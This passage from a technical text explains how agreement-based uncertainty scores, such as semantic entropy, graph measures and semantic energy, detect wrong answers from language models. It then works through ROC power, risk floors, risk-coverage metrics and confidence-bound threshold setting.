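The value is in nats because the logarithm is natural. It ranges from 0, if all ten answers have the same meaning, to log 10 (2.30), if all ten differ in meaning.

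The standard version uses the probabilities of the sampled token sequences. Within each group, it adds up the answers' length-normalised probabilities (the geometric mean of each answer's token probabilities), then divides by the total across groups so that the groups' probabilities sum to 1. Suppose each of the seven answers with 1871 has a normalised probability of 0.8, each of the two with 1874 has 0.5, and the one with 1868 has 0.4. The group totals are 5.6, 1.0 and 0.4, which become 0.80, 0.14 and 0.06 after division by 7. The entropy is 0.62, lower than the value from counting because the model also gave higher probabilities to the tokens of the majority answer.

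Published values of semantic entropy are not always comparable. The estimator that Kuhn and colleagues used in 2023 averages −log P(c) equally over the groups, so a group with one answer has as much influence as a group with seven. For three groups with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it gives 1.42, while weighting each group by its probability gives 0.80. A threshold set with one formula therefore does not apply to the other.

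Grouping answers by meaning also corrects the earlier example, in which the sequence score made an uncertain year look safer than "Paris". If the three wordings of "Paris" have a combined probability of 0.95 and a single wrong city has the other 0.05, the entropy over meanings is 0.20. If the favoured year has a probability of 0.60 and four other years split the remaining 0.40 equally, the entropy is 1.23. A filter that accepts the lowest-entropy answers first would now accept "Paris" before the year.

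#### The 2024 tests

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models answered 400 questions from each of five datasets in full sentences, giving 30 combinations of model and dataset. Four datasets covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine and real Google searches, and the fifth contained arithmetic word problems. The researchers withheld the supporting passages that some datasets provide, because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them.

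For each question, the researchers sampled one answer at temperature 0.1, which they marked right or wrong, and ten at temperature 1 to compute the entropy. GPT-3.5 judged entailment between answers. Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.687 for a logistic regression on the models' hidden states. The discrete version, which doesn't need token probabilities, did about as well as the standard one.

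A second test used biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who have a Wikipedia page but little other coverage online. The researchers split the biographies into 150 factual claims, because two versions of a whole biography could cover different topics without disagreeing about facts. A language model then wrote questions that each claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. Each claim's score was the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim, averaged over the claim's questions. Discrete semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than P(True) and than asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true. P(True) had slightly higher accuracy once the system rejected more than the riskiest 20% of claims.

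These results made semantic entropy a standard comparison for later methods. But the models tested are now old, and Farquhar and colleagues observed that P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap may differ for current models.

### Graph measures: EigV, Deg and Ecc

Two-way entailment classifies every pair of answers as either the same or different, but meanings can partly overlap. In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) give the example of a question about which city had Zeus as its patron god. The answers "Olympia" and "Greece" are related but not equivalent. They therefore give each pair of answers a similarity between 0 and 1. They then treat the answers as points in a graph, linked by these similarities, and compute three scores from the graph.

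Three measures of similarity between two answers were compared: the overlap between their words, the entailment model's probability that one entails the other, and 1 minus its probability that they contradict each other. Entailment worked best overall. The contradiction measure can fail when answers differ without contradicting one another. For example, when asked why the plague of Athens was so devastating, a model gave ten mostly poor answers, including fleas, returning soldiers and the start of the farming season. Few of these contradict one another, so the uncertainty computed from contradiction was low even though the answers had little in common.

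Let W be the matrix of similarities among m answers, with the two directions averaged for each pair. The *degree* of an answer is the sum of its row in W, including its similarity of 1 to itself. D is the diagonal matrix of these degrees.

**Deg** is the average dissimilarity over all pairs:

Deg = (m² − sum of all degrees) / m².

If similarity is always either 0 or 1, each of the seven answers with 1871 has a degree of 7, each of the two with 1874 has a degree of 2, and the remaining answer has a degree of 1. The degrees add up to 49 + 4 + 1 = 54, so Deg is (100 − 54)/100, or 0.46. This is also the chance that two random draws from the ten answers, with replacement, have different meanings.

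**EigV** estimates the number of meanings among the answers. It sums max(0, 1 − λ) over the eigenvalues λ of the normalised graph Laplacian, L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2), where I is the identity matrix. With all-or-nothing similarity, each group contributes one eigenvalue of 0, and the rest are 1. The ten answers form three groups, so they have three eigenvalues of 0 and seven of 1, and EigV is 3.

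Partial similarity lowers both scores. If each 1871 answer had a similarity of 0.5 to each 1874 answer, perhaps because the wording left it unclear whether they disagreed, Deg would fall from 0.46 to 0.32. One of the three zero eigenvalues would rise to 0.76, so EigV would fall from 3 to 1 + 1 + 0.24 = 2.24, or slightly more than two meanings.

**Ecc**, short for eccentricity, uses the eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. Their entries give each answer a position in space, with similar answers close together. Ecc is the square root of the sum of the answers' squared distances from their average position. For the poet, keeping one eigenvector per group gives √2, or 1.41. When similarity is all-or-nothing and one eigenvector is kept per group, Ecc equals √(k − 1) for k groups, so it ranks questions in the same order as EigV.

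The next table compares the scores for four ways ten answers can divide into groups. It assumes that similarity is all-or-nothing and, for SelfCheckGPT, that the system returns an answer from the largest group.

| Score | All ten agree | 7, 2 and 1 | 5 and 5 | All ten differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| EigV | 1 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Ecc | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | 3 |
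| Deg | 0 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompting version | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The scores rank the two middle columns differently. Entropy, EigV and Ecc rank an even split between two answers as safer than the poet's 7, 2 and 1 split, because the even split has fewer meanings. Deg and SelfCheckGPT rank it as riskier. The even split is riskier if the system returns the most common answer and the model's sampling frequencies are a fair guide to its accuracy.

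#### Scoring the question or the answer

Semantic entropy, EigV and the versions of Deg and Ecc described so far measure how much the samples vary, so they assign one score to the whole question. The poet's entropy is 0.80 whether the system returns 1871 or 1868. Lin and colleagues distinguish this uncertainty from confidence in a particular answer, which they derive from the same graph. An answer's degree divided by m is 0.7 for 1871, 0.2 for 1874 and 0.1 for 1868. For Ecc, a smaller distance from the average position means higher confidence, and the distances are 0.21 for 1871, 0.63 for 1874 and 0.95 for 1868. Subtracting the degree measure from 1 gives uncertainty scores of 0.3 for 1871 and 0.9 for 1868, the same as SelfCheckGPT's.

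Lin and colleagues tested the measures on OPT, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and GPT-3.5, using three question-answering datasets and 20 samples per question. For LLaMA on TriviaQA, keeping the half of the questions with the lowest Deg raised accuracy from 62% to around 90%. Scoring individual answers generally predicted whether a particular answer was right better than scoring the question did. A system that returns one of its samples, or a separate answer generated at low temperature, should therefore check which group that answer falls in.

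### Why counted scores tie at zero

Discrete semantic entropy with ten samples can take only 39 values, because ten answers can divide into groups in 42 ways, ignoring order, and some of these have the same entropy. The lowest value is 0 and the next is 0.33, for a split of nine to one. Groups of 6, 2, 1 and 1 have an entropy of 1.09, and so do groups of 4, 3 and 3, although the most common answer appears six times in the first case and four in the second.

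Questions on which all ten answers match get a score of exactly zero, regardless of the model's confidence. Phillips and colleagues' TriviaQA results showed that there can be many such questions, and these ties limit a developer's choice of how many answers to keep. Sequence probabilities don't break the ties, because a single group has a probability of 1 after normalisation and therefore an entropy of zero. Graded similarities can break them, but the resulting differences in score may come from wording instead of reliability.

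A model can also repeat a mistake by chance. If it gives the same wrong answer with probability 0.9, the probability that ten samples all give that answer is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The probability is 59% with five samples and 12% with 20. Extra samples make it more likely that another answer appears, but they don't show which answer is right. If a model gives one answer nine times in ten and a second answer the rest of the time, its agreement scores have the same distribution whether the more frequent answer is right or wrong.

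Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, measured how often unanimous answers are wrong. They used two models, Qwen3-8B and Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B, and two sets of short factual questions, TriviaQA in English and CSQA in Chinese. Among the questions for which all samples had the same meaning, the share of wrong answers was:

| Model | TriviaQA | CSQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 25% | 44% |
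| ERNIE-21B-A3B | 14% | 23% |

A developer who accepted only unanimous answers would have had these error rates. Semantic entropy has no setting stricter than unanimity, so in each of the four tests it could have met a 10% error target only by rejecting every answer.

#### Semantic Energy

Ma and colleagues try to separate these tied answers by using *logits*, the raw scores from which a model computes its token probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so two tokens with logits of 20 and 18 have the same probabilities as they would with logits of 5 and 3. Ma and colleagues argue that the overall size of the logits, which is lost in the probabilities, carries information, because earlier work on other neural networks found larger logits for inputs that resembled the training data.

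The method samples and groups answers in the same way as semantic entropy. It defines each chosen token's energy as the negative of its logit and averages the energies over the answer's tokens. It then sums these averages within each group and divides by the total number of samples. Lower energy means lower uncertainty. If all ten answers agree on each of two questions, but the average logit is 20 for the first and 15 for the second, the energies are −20 and −15, and a filter would accept the first question's answer before the second's. For the poet, with an average logit of 20 throughout, the energy is −14 for 1871 and −2 for 1868, so the score also depends on which answer the system returns.

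Semantic entropy was the only published method in the main comparison. Over all questions, AUROC rose by 3 to 6 percentage points:

| Model and dataset | Entropy, all questions | Energy, all questions | Energy, unanimous answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.621 |
| Qwen3-8B, CSQA | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.667 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.658 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, CSQA | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.589 |

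For the unanimous answers, semantic entropy is always zero, so its AUROC is 0.5. Energy raised this by 13 points on average, but many wrong answers still ranked ahead of right ones.

The theoretical basis is also uncertain. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the usual training objective does not directly determine the logits' overall level. Ma and colleagues concede that logits behave like energies only because of how developers initialise and regularise the network. The threshold would therefore have to be reset for each model. The method also needs access to the logits, because their level cannot be recovered from token probabilities. In practice, this means developers have to run the model themselves.

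### The cost of sampling

Most of the computation goes into generating the answers, which explains the roughly ninefold difference in Tong and colleagues' timings. Running the samples in parallel reduces the wait but not the total computation. If a model writes out long reasoning before it answers, it has to do so for every sample.

Grouping the answers takes less computation than sampling them. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing group reduces the number of pairs to check. In the poet example, 11 to 23 pairs are enough, depending on the order in which the answers arrive, and each pair needs up to two entailment checks. The graph measures need all 45 pairs. Kuhn and colleagues used an entailment model with 1.5 billion parameters and found that it added little computation compared with sampling from a 30-billion-parameter model. Grouping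 takes a larger share of the computation if a large commercial model checks entailment, or if the model that answers the questions is small.

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, reduce the number of samples with a Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy. Instead of treating the observed shares as the true probabilities, the method considers every possible set of probabilities for the meanings, weights each by how well it fits the samples, and averages the resulting entropies. If there are K possible meanings, N samples and c_j samples with meaning j, the basic estimate is

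ψ(Kα + N + 1) − Σ [(α + c_j) / (Kα + N)] ψ(α + c_j + 1).

Here ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm, and α sets the strength of the initial assumption that all meanings are equally likely. With K = 3 and α = 1, the estimate for the poet example is 0.85, close to the 0.80 obtained by counting. The difference is larger when all the samples agree. The Bayesian estimate is 0.78 for two matching answers and 0.47 for ten, because two matching answers are weaker evidence than ten, whereas counting gives 0 in both cases.

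The full method learns from training questions how many meanings to expect, since K is unknown in practice. It also uses the probability of each sampled sequence as a lower limit on the probability of its meaning. If the model generated "1871" with a probability of 0.95, that meaning must have a probability of at least 0.95, so one sample is enough to show that the entropy is low. The system can then stop sampling when the estimate is precise enough and draw more samples for harder questions.

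Ciosek and colleagues tested this method with Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small 24B on four of the five datasets from the 2024 tests. For each pairing of model and dataset, they generated 100 answers to each of 1,000 questions, used 200 of the questions to learn the expected number of meanings, and tested on the other 800. On average, the method needed 41% fewer samples than the earlier estimators to reach the same AUROC, or about six instead of ten.

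The Bayesian estimate helps most when there are very few samples. Averaged over the twelve combinations, it had an AUROC of 0.75 with two samples per question, compared with 0.68 for counting. With five samples, it had 0.78 and counting had 0.76. With one sample, its AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.84, while counting can do no better than chance. For Mistral, however, the Bayesian estimate needed at least three samples to outperform sequence log-probability and P(True).

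### Sampling temperature

Agreement scores need some randomness in the sampling, because at temperature 0 the model gives the same answer every time and every question looks certain. Raising the temperature makes the answers more varied but less accurate. Kuhn and colleagues found, with OPT models on TriviaQA, that semantic entropy separated right and wrong answers best at a temperature of 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues used 1.0 with newer models and did not find the method particularly sensitive to the sampling settings.

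Changing the temperature can change the scores even when it has little effect on AUROC. Suppose the poet's birth year is a single token and the model gives three years probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at temperature 1. Halving the temperature squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, giving 0.907, 0.074 and 0.019. The entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.35. The chance that ten samples all give the most likely year, 1871, rises from 3% to 38%, so many more questions would tie at a score of zero. A developer who changes the temperature therefore has to set the threshold again.

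### Errors in grouping

The entailment model can split answers that mean the same or merge answers that conflict. Splitting raises the entropy and makes the system more likely to withhold a good answer. Merging is more dangerous because it lowers the entropy, which makes the system more likely to keep a wrong answer. If the model puts 1871 and 1874 in the same group, the poet's answers form groups of nine and one, and the entropy drops from 0.80 to 0.33.

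Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment model against 300 hand-labelled examples and found it 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5% accurate on CoQA, a dataset of questions about a given passage. Even a low error rate can matter because each question needs several comparisons. Establishing that ten answers all match takes nine comparisons, and if each went wrong independently 7.3% of the time, about half of such questions would have at least one error. Fewer questions would be affected if errors concentrate on difficult wordings, as they probably do.

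Whether a grouping is an error can depend on what the user needs. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 70B sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so Farquhar and colleagues' procedure put the answers in different groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation. When counting groups, Lin and colleagues use a looser rule that merges two answers if entailment is more probable than contradiction in both directions. This can keep such answers together, but it may also merge vague answers just because they do not conflict.

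Ciosek and colleagues found that the code for the 2024 tests occasionally put identical answers in different groups, because the entailment model did not classify a sentence as entailing itself. Checking for identical text before calling the entailment model prevents this and saves computation.

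## How separation of right from wrong answers sets the number kept

Published tests of uncertainty scores mostly report AUROC, but a developer with an error target needs to know the power, which is the share of correct answers that the filter will still return. Power depends on how often the model is right, on the error target, and on the shape of the ROC curve near its left end.

### From the ROC curve to the accepted error rate

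Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. A threshold accepts 60% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones, so the system returns 420 right answers and 15 wrong ones. The error rate among the returned answers is 15/435, or 3.4%.

In general, let p be the share of answers that are right, T the share of right answers that the threshold accepts (the power) and F the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

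accepted error rate = (1 − p)F / ((1 − p)F + pT).

Setting this to be at most the error target α and rearranging gives

T / F ≥ (1 − α)(1 − p) / (αp).

With p = 0.7 and α = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.285/0.035, or about 8.14. To meet the target, the share of right answers that a threshold accepts must be at least 8.14 times the share of wrong answers it accepts.

The condition is easier to read in odds. Before filtering, this model gives 7 right answers for every 3 wrong ones, or odds of 2.33 to 1. An error rate of 5% means 19 right answers for every wrong one, or odds of 19 to 1. Filtering multiplies the odds by T/F, so T/F must be at least 19 divided by 2.33, or 8.14, to keep the error rate within 5%.

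A ROC plot has F on the horizontal axis and T on the vertical axis. Points with the same T/F lie on a straight line through the origin, so each accepted error rate has its own line. The line for a 5% target has a slope of 8.14. Thresholds on or above that line meet the target, and the best of them has the largest T. A looser target or a more accurate model makes the line less steep, which leaves more of the curve above it.

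For the ten answers from the first section, a 15% target gives the line a slope of 2.43. Accepting seven answers gives T = 6/7 and F = 1/3, a ratio of 2.57, which is just above the slope. The curve drops below the line at answer 3 and rises back above it at answer 7, so a search that stopped at the first failure would keep two answers instead of seven. For a 10% target, the slope is 3.86, and only the first two answers can be kept.

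Since T cannot exceed 1, a threshold that meets the 5% target can accept at most 1/8.14, or 12%, of the wrong answers. The curve over the remaining 88% of the plot's width has no effect on power at this target, although it still counts towards AUROC.

The same plot also shows coverage, which equals pT + (1 − p)F. Points with equal coverage therefore lie on straight lines with slope −(1 − p)/p, as *ROC Curves in Cost Space* points out. When a threshold meets the target exactly, right answers make up a share 1 − α of the accepted ones, so coverage is pT/(1 − α). With p = 0.7 and α = 0.05, even a perfect score could reach a coverage of only 0.7/0.95, or 74%, because the model produces too few right answers for the system to accept more.

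### Power at different values of AUROC

AUROC alone does not fix power, but it does once we assume a shape for the curve. A common assumption is that the scores of right answers and those of wrong answers both follow normal distributions with the same spread. If the two averages are d standard deviations apart and the threshold lies t standard deviations above the average for right answers, then

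T = Φ(t), F = Φ(t − d), AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. For an AUROC of 0.85, d is 1.47. The best threshold at the 5% target lies 0.13 standard deviations below the average for right answers, where T is 44.7% and F is 5.5%.

The table gives the results for a model that is right 70% of the time and a 5% target.

| AUROC | Power | Coverage |
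|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 7% |
| 0.85 | 45% | 33% |
| 0.90 | 66% | 49% |
| 0.95 | 86% | 63% |
| 1.00 | 100% | 74% |

Small differences in AUROC can therefore mean large differences in how many answers a system keeps. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, grouping answers by meaning raised the average AUROC of entropy from 0.691 to 0.790. Under the assumptions of the table, these values correspond to powers of 1% and 21%. The actual powers would depend on the shape of each ROC curve and the accuracy of each model. They would also be somewhat lower, because a developer who sets the threshold from a limited calibration set has to leave a margin for chance.

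A 5% error rate among accepted answers is an average, and the answers closest to the threshold are more likely to be wrong. With an AUROC of 0.90, an answer scoring exactly at the best threshold has a 15% chance of being wrong. The system can return it and still average 5% because answers with much lower scores are wrong far less than 5% of the time. Chow's rule applies a limit to each answer separately, so it would reject this one if the limit were 5%.

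### Risk floors

In the normal model, lowering the threshold always raises T/F, so every target can be met by some threshold, though that threshold may keep very few answers. With real scores, lowering the threshold may not always raise T/F, so some targets may be impossible to meet.

Suppose a system samples three answers per question and uses the number of different meanings as its score. The score can then take only three values. For 1,000 questions, the counts might be:

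| Different meanings | Right | Wrong | Accepted error rate with the threshold here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 420 | 30 | 30/450 = 6.7% |
| 2 | 245 | 30 | 60/725 = 8.3% |
| 3 | 35 | 240 | 300/1,000 = 30% |

The ROC curve goes from the origin to (0.1, 0.6), then to (0.2, 0.95) and finally to (1, 1). The area under it is 0.03 + 0.0775 + 0.78, or 0.89, which would look good in a published comparison. But the power is zero, because a 5% target requires a T/F of 8.14, and T/F is 6 at the lowest score and smaller everywhere else. A normal score with an AUROC of only 0.75 would keep 9% of the right answers at the same target.

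This score has a risk floor of 6.7%. If s is the largest value of T/F anywhere on the useful part of the curve, the floor is

1 / (1 + s × p/(1 − p)).

This happens because 30 wrong answers share the lowest score with 420 right ones. Accepting a random half of these 450 answers would not help, because it would halve both T and F and leave their ratio at 6. Ma and colleagues found error rates of 14% to 44% among unanimous answers, which are risk floors of the same kind.

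A developer can lower the floor with any second signal that even roughly separates right from wrong among the tied answers. If that signal led the system to drop 10 of the 30 wrong answers and 40 of the 420 right ones, 20 of the remaining 400 would be wrong, or exactly 5%. Power would rise from zero to 54%. Phillips and colleagues combine semantic entropy with a correctness probe for this reason.

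A wider spread of scores among the wrong answers can have the same effect as ties. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers are both normally distributed, but those of the wrong answers have twice the standard deviation, and the averages are far enough apart to give an AUROC of 0.90. The wider distribution puts some wrong answers among the very lowest scores. As the threshold falls, T/F rises to about 6.7 and then declines, so the accepted error rate never goes below 6.0%. The power is therefore zero, compared with 66% for equal spreads at the same AUROC.

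The next table compares these scores with another that is lower for 60% of the right answers than for any wrong answer and orders the remaining answers at random. The model is right 70% of the time in every case.

| Score | AUROC | Risk floor | Power at a 5% target | Power at a 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, equal spread | 0.75 | none | 9% | 35% |
| 60% of right answers ahead of every wrong one | 0.80 | none | 63% | 67% |
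| Three values | 0.89 | 6.7% | 0% | 95% |
| Normal, equal spread | 0.90 | none | 66% | 85% |
| Normal, wrong answers twice as spread out | 0.90 | 6.0% | 0% | 93% |

The score with three values is the best of the five at a 10% target but useless at 5%. A developer who picked it for its performance at one target would have to choose again if the target changed.

Near a risk floor, small changes in the model's accuracy can also greatly change how many right answers the system returns. If the model were right 75% of the time and the ROC curve of the three-valued score stayed the same, a 5% target would require a ratio of 6.33, and the system still could not return any of its right answers. At 76%, the required ratio would fall to 6, and the system could return 60% of them.

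Marking errors can make the error rate appear to have a minimum above zero. If the reference list wrongly marks 3% of right answers as wrong, whatever their uncertainty scores, the measured error rate cannot fall below 3%, even if the score separates right from wrong answers perfectly. For strict targets, answers with low uncertainty scores that were marked wrong are worth checking by hand.

### Accuracy, target and the value of a better score

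The model's accuracy and the error target affect power only through the required ratio, (1 − α)(1 − p)/(αp). The table shows the power for several combinations, again assuming normally distributed scores with equal spread.

| Share right | Error target | Required T/F | AUROC 0.75 | AUROC 0.85 | AUROC 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1% | 42.4 | under 0.1% | 7% | 23% |
| 50% | 5% | 19.0 | 1% | 20% | 42% |
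| 70% | 5% | 8.1 | 9% | 45% | 66% |
| 70% | 10% | 3.9 | 35% | 72% | 85% |
| 90% | 5% | 2.1 | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| 70% | 20% | 1.7 | 81% | 94% | 98% |
| 95% | 5% | 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, the model already meets the target without a filter, so no score is needed. At a 20% target and 70% accuracy, raising the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.90 raises the power from 81% to 98%, which may not justify ten times the computation. At a 1% target, the same improvement raises the share of right answers the system returns from almost none to about a quarter.

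Improving the model can increase the number of correct answers kept by more than improving the uncertainty score does. A system might start with 70% accuracy, an AUROC of 0.75 and a 5% error target. Raising AUROC to 0.90 would let it answer 46% of all questions correctly, while raising accuracy to 90% and leaving AUROC at 0.75 would let it answer 63% correctly. This comparison assumes that AUROC stays the same when the model changes. If the new model mainly avoids the mistakes that were easy to detect, the remaining errors will be harder to separate from right answers, and AUROC will fall.

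Real data show the same dependence on the target. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) filtered the verdicts of a language model that judged whether another model's answers were correct. The judge could search the web when unsure, and it returned no verdict if it stayed unsure. They used Qwen3-8B as both the judge and the answering model, with 2,000 questions per dataset, and compared three uncertainty scores: the entropy of the judge's true-or-false verdict, a probe on its hidden states, and a version of the judge fine-tuned to predict its own errors. Average coverage over 100 random splits of the questions was as follows.

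| Error target | TriviaQA: entropy | TriviaQA: probe | TriviaQA: fine-tuned | PopQA: entropy | PopQA: probe | PopQA: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 31% | 71% |
| 10% | 63% | 14% | 70% | 87% | 82% | 94% |
| 15% | 91% | 90% | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With web results, the judge was wrong on about 16% of the TriviaQA questions and 12% of those from PopQA, which includes many questions on obscure subjects. Once the target error rate exceeded these levels, all three scores accepted every verdict, as the formula predicts. At stricter targets, their ranking changed. On PopQA, the probe kept far more verdicts than entropy at a 5% target but slightly fewer at 10%. On TriviaQA, only entropy kept any verdicts at 5%, while the fine-tuned judge kept the most at 10%. Observed error rates stayed within the target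 for every score, so the choice of score changed only how many verdicts the system returned. The coverage figures already include the margin for a limited calibration set.

### Why only the order of the scores counts

A threshold divides the answers into those at or below it and those above. If the developer replaces every score with its logarithm, its square root or any other function that always rises with the score, and converts the threshold in the same way, the division does not change. T, F, AUROC and power therefore stay the same. For example, perplexity and the length-normalised log-probability always give the same power.

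This also means that a filter does not need a score that works as a probability. *Calibration* here means that answers with a stated confidence of 90% are right 90% of the time. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, found an image classifier that was right on only half of the images to which it gave a confidence between 0.90 and 0.91. A user who took that confidence literally would be misled. But the classifier's confidence had an AUROC of 0.94, so a filter with a threshold set from marked examples could use it well. Correcting the confidence with a single rising curve would make it more accurate as a probability but would not increase the number of answers the system can keep.

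Some adjustments that look like rescaling do change the order. Dividing each answer's log-probability by its own length moves long answers ahead of short ones, because the divisor differs between answers. If a system rounds confidences of 91 and 94 to 90, it can no longer separate those answers, and enough such ties can create a risk floor. Using a different formula to convert scores for each type of question also changes the order across types, which can help if, for example, the same entropy goes with more errors in biomedical questions than in trivia.

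### Risk-coverage curves

ROC curves leave out the model's accuracy, so the developer has to account for it through the slope of the line. A *risk-coverage curve*, which *AUC-based Selective Classification* (2022) credits to El-Yaniv and Wiener, includes accuracy. It plots the error rate among accepted answers against coverage as the threshold moves. An error target is a horizontal line on this plot, and the developer looks for the highest coverage at which the curve lies on or below it. A developer who instead has to answer a fixed share of questions can draw a vertical line at that coverage and read off the error rate where it meets the curve.

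For the ten answers, the curve has these values:

| Coverage | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted error rate | 0% | 0% | 33% | 25% | 20% | 17% | 14% | 25% | 22% | 30% |

A score that orders answers at random gives, on average, a flat risk-coverage curve at the model's overall error rate, here 30%, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) notes in a study of software that identifies molecules. If there is a risk floor, the curve stops falling, or turns upwards, as coverage shrinks.

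The *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC) summarises the curve in one number, and lower is better. On a marked sample, it is the accepted error rate averaged over all coverages. For the ten answers it is 0.187, compared with 0.30 for a random order and 0.065 for a perfect one. Phillips and colleagues report the *excess* area, which is the AURC minus that of a perfect order, or 0.122 here. Franc and colleagues interpret AURC as the error rate to expect at a randomly chosen coverage.

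#### Comparing different models

Ding and colleagues prove that when two scores rank the answers of equally accurate models, one score's ROC curve is at least as good as the other's everywhere if and only if its risk-coverage curve is too. That score then has at least as much power at every target. When the curves cross, as several in the risk-floor table do, the better score depends on the target.

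When models differ in accuracy, AUROC can rank the less accurate one higher. Ding and colleagues took a classifier that was right on 95.3% of 10,000 test images and changed its 300 least confident right answers into wrong ones. The altered classifier was no better at any threshold and worse at some, yet its AUROC rose from 0.937 to 0.981 because the added errors all had high uncertainty and were easy to detect. AURC rose from 0.44% to 0.61%, correctly showing that the classifier had become worse. AUROC alone is therefore not a reliable basis for choosing between language models.

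Scores for the same model can also differ in ways that AUROC does not measure. In Phillips and colleagues' test of Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy and a semantic entropy probe had AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.748, but excess areas of 0.170 and 0.123. The test set had only 150 questions, so the difference is uncertain.

#### How much weight confident errors deserve

AURC gives great weight to wrong answers with low scores, because each one raises the error rate among accepted answers at every higher coverage, especially where the system accepts few answers. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) expresses the area as an average in which each error's weight depends on its rank. In the terms used here, an error a fraction u of the way through the ranking has a weight of −log u, which is 4.6 for an error 1% of the way through, 0.69 for one in the middle and zero for one at the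 end. Among the ten answers, the wrong answer in third place accounts for 77% of the area.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this weight excessive. They show that AURC can prefer a system that is both less accurate and worse at ranking its errors. In a real case with CIFAR-10 images, four confident errors out of 446 strongly affected the result, and the images behind such errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Their alternative, the *area under the generalised risk-coverage curve* (AUGRC), averages the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer, (1 − p)F, instead of the error rate among accepted answers. It has a simple formula:

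AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × p(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2.

For the ten answers, AUGRC is 0.06 + 0.045 = 0.105. This is half the probability that, of two randomly drawn answers, either both are wrong or only one is wrong and it has the lower uncertainty score. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores for image classifiers, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of six datasets.

AUGRC is better than AUROC for comparing models because it improves whenever accuracy or AUROC does. For a single model, however, p is fixed, so AUGRC ranks scores exactly as AUROC does. It therefore ranks the score with three values (0.069) well ahead of the normal score with an AUROC of 0.75 (0.098), although only the normal score keeps any answers at a 5% target. AURC gives heavy weight to confident errors, but this is less of a flaw for a developer with a strict target, because those errors prevent the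 system from meeting it.

But AURC averages over all coverages, including many the developer would never use. A more direct measure is the coverage at the chosen error target, which *When should we trust the annotation?* reports alongside the area. Estimating this coverage takes more data than estimating AURC, because at strict targets it depends on few accepted answers. At 10% coverage on a test set of 150 questions, the system accepts 15 answers, and one wrong answer among them makes the observed error rate 6.7%.

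## Setting the threshold with a confidence bound

A guarantee needs a margin for chance, which a *confidence bound* provides. This bound is a limit, computed from the calibration set, that the true error rate is unlikely to exceed. In the ten-answer example, one of the seven answers accepted at a threshold of 0.45 was wrong. With a failure allowance of 5%, the bound is 52%, far above the 15% target.

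### The procedure

The developer chooses an error target α and a failure allowance δ, then takes four steps:

1. Run the system on the calibration questions, record each answer's uncertainty score and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. At each candidate threshold, count the accepted answers (m) and the wrong answers among them (w).
3. From m and w, compute an upper bound on the true accepted error rate at that threshold.
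4. Keep the largest threshold whose bound is at most α, with a precaution, described below, against the luck that comes from trying many thresholds.

The error rate among accepted answers at the chosen threshold is then at most α, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. If no threshold passes, the system abstains on every question. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which applies the procedure to image classifiers, labels this outcome "not certified" rather than reporting an error rate of zero.

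The guarantee holds only if the calibration answers are not used to build the filter. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) states that the model, the score and the candidate thresholds must all be independent of the answers used to test them. A developer who trains a correctness probe therefore needs one set of marked answers to train the probe and another to set the threshold.

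### The Clopper–Pearson and Hoeffding bounds

If the questions are drawn independently from one source, each answer accepted at a fixed threshold is wrong with the same probability R, the true error rate among accepted answers. The number of errors in m accepted answers then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in m tosses of a biased coin.

The *Clopper–Pearson bound*, published in 1934, is the largest R at which w or fewer errors would still occur with probability at least δ. It solves

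Σ C(m, j) Rʲ (1 − R)^(m − j) = δ, summed over j from 0 to w,

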